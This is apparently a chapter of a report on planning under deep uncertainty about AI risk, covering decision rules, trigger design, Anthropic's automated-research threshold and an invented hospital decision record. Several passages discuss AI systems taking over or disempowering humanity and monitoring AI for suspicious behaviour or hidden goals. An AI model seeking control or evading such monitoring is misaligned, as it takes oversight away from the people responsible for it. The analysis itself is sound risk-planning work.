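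*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared robust strategies with maximising expected value and with the precautionary principle, using a simple model of a lake that pollution could suddenly ruin once it passed an unknown level. It found the robust strategies preferable when a catastrophe was possible and its probability was deeply uncertain. An organisation using this approach still has to decide how much performance to give up for robustness and which futures to test. The share of tested futures in which a strategy succeeds is not the probability that it will succeed, and the same caution applies to counting outcomes in the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*.

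### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The calculation is very different for a government that can make extinction less likely. If it values a life at $10 million, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A $10 billion safety programme would then be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 million. If the risk were 0.1%, the programme would need to remove only one part in 8,000 of it. On this reasoning, whether the risk is 10% or 0.1% hardly affects the decision.

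That should make the government suspicious, because the same reasoning would justify spending $80 million on any proposal with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007, and Nick Bostrom wrote it as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet.

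Ignoring probabilities makes the problem worse. A planner using *minimax cost* chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the ministry's example, that means buying all four measures. Anderson and Zachary point out that if every option does terribly in one scenario, that scenario determines the choice, even if it is extremely unlikely and the options hardly differ in it. If the ministry added an AI takeover to its scenarios, it would have to choose whichever plan left it slightly better off after the takeover. Minimax regret avoids this because regret is zero in any scenario where the choice makes no difference.

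Ignoring any probability below a floor such as 1 in 10,000, as some people suggest, gives different results depending on the period the probability covers. A yearly risk of 3% is about 1 in 12,000 per day, so someone who applied the floor each day would never prepare for it.

Current takeover estimates are too high to count as Pascal's mugging. Even the 0.12% that sceptics gave for existential catastrophe by 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment is about 1 in 830, and engineers routinely design bridges and dams for rarer events. But a particular measure may have such a tiny effect that nobody can tell whether it helps or harms. A safety programme might reduce the risk by one in a billion, or increase it by the same amount by giving developers ideas for more powerful systems. Even with 8 billion lives at stake, the government needs evidence that the programme reduces the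 risk more than its side effects increase it.

An ordinary organisation has a simpler defence against tiny probabilities of huge losses, because it can't lose more than it has. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $100 million justifies spending at most 10 cents to prevent it.

### When precaution forbids everything

Strong versions of the *precautionary principle* forbid any step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Releasing a more powerful AI model might contribute to a takeover. Pausing might hand the lead to a less careful developer or delay a treatment for cancer. The principle forbids both, along with everything in between. Sunstein thought the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

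That objection is convincing against the strong versions, but not against a weaker one. Dominitz and Manski build on the work of the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who pointed out that some options are more exposed to unknown dangers than others. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will make the more exposed option look better than it is.

Suppose the ministry is deciding whether to replace its caseworkers with AI. Across the outcomes it has foreseen, replacing them has a weighted advantage of $3 million. If something unforeseen happens, the ministry expects to be at least $40 million better off with the caseworkers. It should keep them if the weight it gives to unforeseen outcomes is more than 3 ÷ 40, or 0.075. Dominitz and Manski stress that this weight is a judgement about how seriously to take an outcome as a possibility, not a probability, and admit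 that people may find it hard to choose.

This version gives an answer only when one option is clearly more exposed to surprises than the other. That is plausible for a ministry about to lose the only staff who can do its work by hand. It is much less clear for a national pause on AI development, because supporters and opponents each expect the other side's policy to bring the worse surprises.

### Acting on flawed models

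titotal ended the critique of the AI 2027 models by objecting to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". The advice was to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and to avoid any action that would backfire badly if the forecast proved wrong.

*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by someone who works on AI governance, accepts most of the technical criticism but not the advice. It argues that people who refuse to act on a bad model are still acting on some other model, often an unstated one, such as the assumption that it is usually best to stay in one's current job. It reports that, after reading such forecasts, people had moved into AI safety, saved more money, or put off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. It calls these reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage if AI developed slowly. That is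 true of most of them, but people who put off having children may no longer be able to have them later.

The claim that inaction is also a bet is partly right, because a ministry that turns down the second supplier is betting that the chance of losing the first is below the 2% threshold. The sceptic should have to defend that figure as carefully as the forecaster defends 20%.

In the comments under titotal's post, Eli Lifland largely agreed that people shouldn't do things that would backfire if AI took decades. But he thought it was hard to choose a robust plan without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility is. Ben West asked which less shoddy models he should use for his decisions. Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide range of them, including some in which AI progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's model very little weight.

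The commenter JWS argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none. One example was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Another was a paper on government debt that supporters of austerity cited across Europe, until other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Numbers can make a weak argument more persuasive. An organisation can limit the damage by working out its thresholds before it looks at the model. It then asks only whether the probability is above 2%, and doesn't get attached to a particular date.

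*The practical value of flawed models* makes its best point about policy work, where there may be no plan that works whether powerful AI arrives soon or decades from now. Someone who expects it within a few years might join a state government or work with the current administration straight away, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Splitting effort between the two approaches could fail on either timeline.

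Suppose a campaign for emergency rules would achieve 10 points of good if AI arrives soon and 2 if it arrives late. Training specialists would achieve 1 and 8, and splitting the effort would achieve 3 in both cases. The campaign has a higher expected value than the training if the chance of early arrival is above 40%. Splitting the effort never has the highest expected value, but an organisation planning for the worst case would choose it if the probability could be anything. Even rough evidence about whether the chance is above or below 40% would therefore be valuable. But titotal showed that defensible readings of the same data put superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never, so fitting a model to that data can't provide this evidence.

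A ministry rarely faces such an all-or-nothing choice. It can hire a second supplier without dropping the first, or keep a few caseworkers who know the manual system while AI handles most cases. So titotal's advice suits a ministry better than a policy campaigner who has only one career to commit.

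## Plans that change when the evidence changes

The ministry can act without settling the question permanently. It can sign a one-year contract with a second supplier, decide now what would make it renew or drop the contract, and check on a set date whether that has happened. This is *adaptive planning*, in which planners start with the steps that are cheap or urgent, keep later options open, and choose *signposts*, the quantities they will watch. A *trigger* is an observable event, named in advance, that starts an agreed action or review.

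### Flood defences on the Thames

In 1953, a storm surge in the North Sea killed 307 people in England. The Thames Barrier, London's main protection against another surge, began operating in 1982, almost 30 years later. Its successor could take as long, and nobody knows how far the sea will rise in the meantime.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The agency assumed the sea would rise by about 90 cm by 2100, but designed the plan to adapt to a rise of 2.7 metres. The plan set out several *pathways*, or sequences of measures in which each step provides protection until the next is ready. One pathway improves the existing barrier, another replaces it, and a more drastic one adds locks. They begin with much the same work on existing walls and banks, so the agency could start before choosing between them.

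The agency watches ten indicators, including the average sea level, the height of surges and the condition of the defences. It checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. After the first full review, its 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The update also set 2040 as the date for choosing the long-term option, which has to be in place by 2070.

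Those 30 years are the *lead time*, and they determine when a trigger has to go off:

trigger level = level at which the current defence fails − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen 50 cm, and replacing it takes 30 years. Work must start by the time the sea has risen 26 cm if it rises 8 mm a year, but by 2 cm if it rises 16 mm a year.

Setting triggers is harder for AI planners because the quantities they watch tend to keep doubling. If a signpost doubles every D months and a measure takes L months to prepare, the trigger has to be set at 2^(−L/D) of the dangerous level. If the signpost doubles every four months and the measure takes a year to prepare, the trigger is one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger is one sixty-fourth, which may be too early to tell a real danger from noise. An organisation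 that can cut its lead time to two months can wait until the signpost reaches 71% of the dangerous level with a four-month doubling time, or 50% with a two-month one.

Shortening the lead time can help more than improving the forecast. Planners on the Thames, for example, keep land free for future flood defences. A ministry could pay a second supplier a small retainer to be ready to take over within two weeks.

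### RAND's review of the forecasts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Gopal Sarma and three colleagues at RAND, recommends a similar approach to AI. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting, while the researchers supplied outlines, checked facts and directed dozens of revisions. The researchers found invented references and overstated claims in the drafts, and each of the four checked every citation at the end. They noticed no consistent bias, but the models may share blind spots, and the companies that make them have a stake in the subject. The review is best used as a guide to other people's work, which is how Sarma and colleagues describe it.

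They are mostly critical of the methods. Few independent teams build forecasting models, and no forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has yet reached its predicted date. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They consider specific dates a weak signal, but consider growth in computing power, investment and the general shift towards earlier dates strong signals.

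The last of these ratings is too generous. Sarma and colleagues give it partly because surveys, prediction markets and models all moved in the same direction, which they treat as independent confirmation. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. One of their main examples, a 13-year shift in the survey by Grace and colleagues, compares answers from 2022 and 2023, so it provided little evidence about 2026.

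Sarma and colleagues point out that premature AI rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hamper defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. On this view, unprepared governments could face dangerous systems without safeguards if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, while governments that prepared will merely have trained specialists and built testing laboratories early if it arrives in 2050. This argument omits the harms of premature rules, and it can also justify almost any spending on precautions.

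Both arguments are right about different measures. A testing laboratory is useful whenever AGI arrives, while strict safety rules that take effect next year make sense only if it may arrive soon. A policy of waiting to see what happens to jobs also depends on a date, because it assumes that change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues recommend different timing for different policies:

| Policy | When to act | Main difficulty |
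|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system first shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody is selling it yet | Governments need access to systems before release |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Stopping and starting wastes money |
| Help for displaced workers | When jobs, wages or productivity change | Benefit and retraining systems take years to set up |

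The last row has the same problem as the wall on the Thames. By the time unemployment rises, it may be too late to start passing laws, so governments would need to prepare the benefit system before there is evidence that they should use it.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat forecasts as scenarios. American defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and agencies could prepare for early AGI in the same way. This avoids long arguments over a percentage, but agencies still need rough probabilities because they can't prepare for every plausible scenario and some preparations are expensive.

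They also suggest reassessing plans that assume a late date if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without human help, or if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Later in the review, however, they caution against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed each time. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

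An organisation can follow both pieces of advice if most triggers start a review and only cheap, reversible steps happen automatically. It would also have to define the 50% figure more precisely. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents covers only the work researchers delegated to them, but someone might take it to mean that the agents do nearly half of the research.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has been using a trigger of this kind for the first link in the takeover argument. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, its models reach the threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. They also reach it if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

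- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect
- that is also double the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling
- if the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration

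Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

On 1 September, Anthropic still judged in its *System Card* (2026) for two new models that their effect on its research was in line with current trends. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that, two months later, the company amended its share-offering filing to say that its estimates and expectations for future models indicated it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's new assessment that the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already.

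On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

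#### A definition fixed in advance

Anthropic's definition is unusually detailed but still open to dispute. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without significant help from AI, and the company was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI. If the pace of progress without AI's help had risen from 1 to 1.5 for long enough to count, the threshold would be 3 rather than 2, and METR's doubling would fall short. Cotra's reading is reasonable only if the older pace is the right baseline.

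The definition was also new. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to correct a poor definition, but if it can do so as it nears the threshold, outsiders can't be sure that reaching the threshold will trigger the planned response.

#### A measurement that others can check

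Anthropic withheld forecasts for its future models from METR's public assessment. According to Zinner, Anthropic also didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. Readers therefore know the company has declared the threshold met, but they can't check its reasons.

Expectations are available earlier than observations. Benchmarks measure the results of past research, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had recognised a past acceleration only afterwards. A trigger based on expectations can make up for that delay, provided an outsider with no stake in the result can examine the forecast.

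Outside checks vary in how much they cover. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR took no payment, but it worked mainly through the interface that customers use, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR had much more internal information when it later assessed the whole company.

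#### Someone bound to act

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway.

Once models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to start ambitious security projects and test its models' tendencies more systematically. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. If a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, Anthropic promises a full outside review. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and should publish comments within 30 days. Since Anthropic's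 November decision is based on future models, it isn't clear whether the review requirement applies yet.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop at this point. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February, partly because an executive saw little sense in a unilateral commitment while competitors raced ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

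Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The leading companies are so close together that these conditions may never be met.

A ministry that relied on Anthropic's trigger would be leaving the decision to a supplier. The ministry can treat the November announcement as a reason to review its plans, but any expensive response should also depend on evidence it can check for itself.

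#### False alarms

Even an unbiased measurement will sometimes set off a trigger by mistake. Suppose AI progress is really running at 1.7 times its old pace, the trigger is set at 2, and measurements have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3. Each measurement has about a 16% chance of reaching 2. If an organisation checks four times a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%.

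Requiring two high readings in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 7%, but it also delays a correct alarm by at least three months. The delay is worth accepting for expensive steps, such as cancelling a building, but an organisation can take cheap ones, such as telephoning the backup supplier, after a single high reading.

### A pause or resilience

Alongside their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or substantial slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. Ideally, the whole industry would pause first, and governments would then reach an international agreement. Besides raising the alignment problem, they warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher.

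Narayanan and Kapoor reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading policy goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophes. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with familiar problems such as inequality, drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse.

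Each side has identified a real risk in acting on the wrong forecast. A long pause would give up benefits and might concentrate power if AI progress would have been gradual anyway. Resilience measures might be useless if an AI could overcome every defence within months. The choice is harder because negotiating an international agreement could take years, and so could building stronger defences.

They could still agree on some measures for different reasons:

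| Measure | For someone who wants a pause | For someone who wants resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, independently checked figures on how far AI automates AI research | Shows how urgent a pause is | Reduces uncertainty |
| Better security at AI companies | Makes it harder for a rival to steal a model and carry on during a pause | Keeps powerful tools from criminals |
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals signs that AI systems have their own goals | Shows which defences need work |
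| Manual fallbacks in essential services | Makes it harder to gain control through computer systems alone | Limits the damage from any failure |

Neither side has endorsed this list, which is inferred from their stated aims. It would not satisfy Lifland and colleagues, who think there is very little time, and Narayanan and Kapoor might object to particular versions, such as security rules that only the largest companies could afford. But governments could begin all four without deciding who is right, and the first would help them decide. They could also draft the terms of a pause now, including how to verify it and what would end it, so that they could start one sooner if they later wanted to.

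Mowshowitz, who wants more time before anyone builds superintelligence, offers a useful test for both camps. He says a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes it will and has no fallback if it comes later. Resilience that takes ten years to build fails the first part of this test, and a campaign that uses up all its money and credibility on a pause in 2027 fails the second.

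### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described a solvent bank that collapses because customers who hear it is about to fail withdraw their money. He called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, for example when a flood warning leads people to strengthen a riverbank that would otherwise have burst.

Both could happen with AI. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers came to use it as a schedule because any company that fell behind would lose business. A forecast of superintelligence in 2027 could likewise attract money and persuade rival governments to hurry. Anthropic's statement about its threshold warned investors of a risk, but it appeared in a document for selling shares, and investors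 could also see faster research as a reason to buy. According to Rijo, the company had signed commitments worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure.

A warning that people heed can look wrong afterwards. Suppose the risk of takeover would be 10% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads governments to reduce the real risk by half a point. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the real risk falls to 5%. The only accurate forecast is the one that already allows for the response:

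f = 10 − 0.5f, so f ≈ 6.7%

If publishing a forecast instead encourages a race, it raises the risk. If the risk starts at 5% and each percentage point in the published forecast adds half a point, a forecast of 5% raises the risk to 7.5%, and only a forecast of 10% matches the resulting risk.

Nobody knows the size or even the direction of this effect for AI takeover. Forecasters can reduce the confusion by publishing two numbers, one that assumes no new response and one that includes the response they expect. The AI Futures Project publishes the first kind, which a government can use to see what may happen if it does nothing. An organisation that can't influence governments or AI companies needs the second kind.

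In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. He later said he had spoken too broadly. Training a radiologist takes at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that followed his advice would have been short of radiologists for years. They might then have had to rely on AI whether or not it was good enough, which would have made the forecast seem correct.

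### A decision record for a hospital group

A written record stops an organisation from changing its reasons after the event. In the example below, which uses invented organisations and amounts, a group of six hospitals relies on one AI supplier for clinical notes, appointments and a first reading of scans. Its two advisers disagree about AI takeover, but the board only has to decide how to prepare for losing the supplier. Each threshold is the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avoid.

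| Item | Entry for 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | Paul Christiano, 16 November 2026: the risk that AIs take over or disempower humanity within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%. |
| **Weakest link** | That AI systems would seek control and be able to take it. This rests on judgement, with no track record. |
| **Range of probabilities** | Takeover within a year: about 10% according to Christiano, far lower according to sceptics. Loss of our AI supplier for over two weeks within a year, from any cause: 4% to 15%, according to our advisers. |
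| **Actions now** | Practise working on paper in every hospital: costs $100,000, avoids $5 million, threshold 2%. Pay a second supplier to be ready within two weeks instead of four months: costs $300,000, avoids a further $10 million, threshold 3%. |
| **Not now** | Run a complete duplicate system: costs $3 million, avoids $15 million, threshold 20%. Cut the number of trainee radiologists. Cancel the new ward. |
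| **Trigger for immediate action** | The supplier announces a withdrawal, or a government restricts a model we use. The duty manager calls in the second supplier the same day. |
| **Triggers for a review within ten working days** | An independent assessor finds that AI has doubled the pace of progress at a second AI company. An AI-assisted attack closes a hospital elsewhere for more than a week. Any of our hospitals fails to handle prescriptions on paper for 24 hours. |
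| **Trigger for standing down** | Both advisers put the chance of losing the supplier below 3% at two reviews in a row. We then end the retainer. |
| **Owner** | The chief operating officer, who can spend up to $500,000 on these measures without returning to the board. The medical director is the deputy. |
| **Next review** | 1 March 2027, after Anthropic's next risk report is due. |
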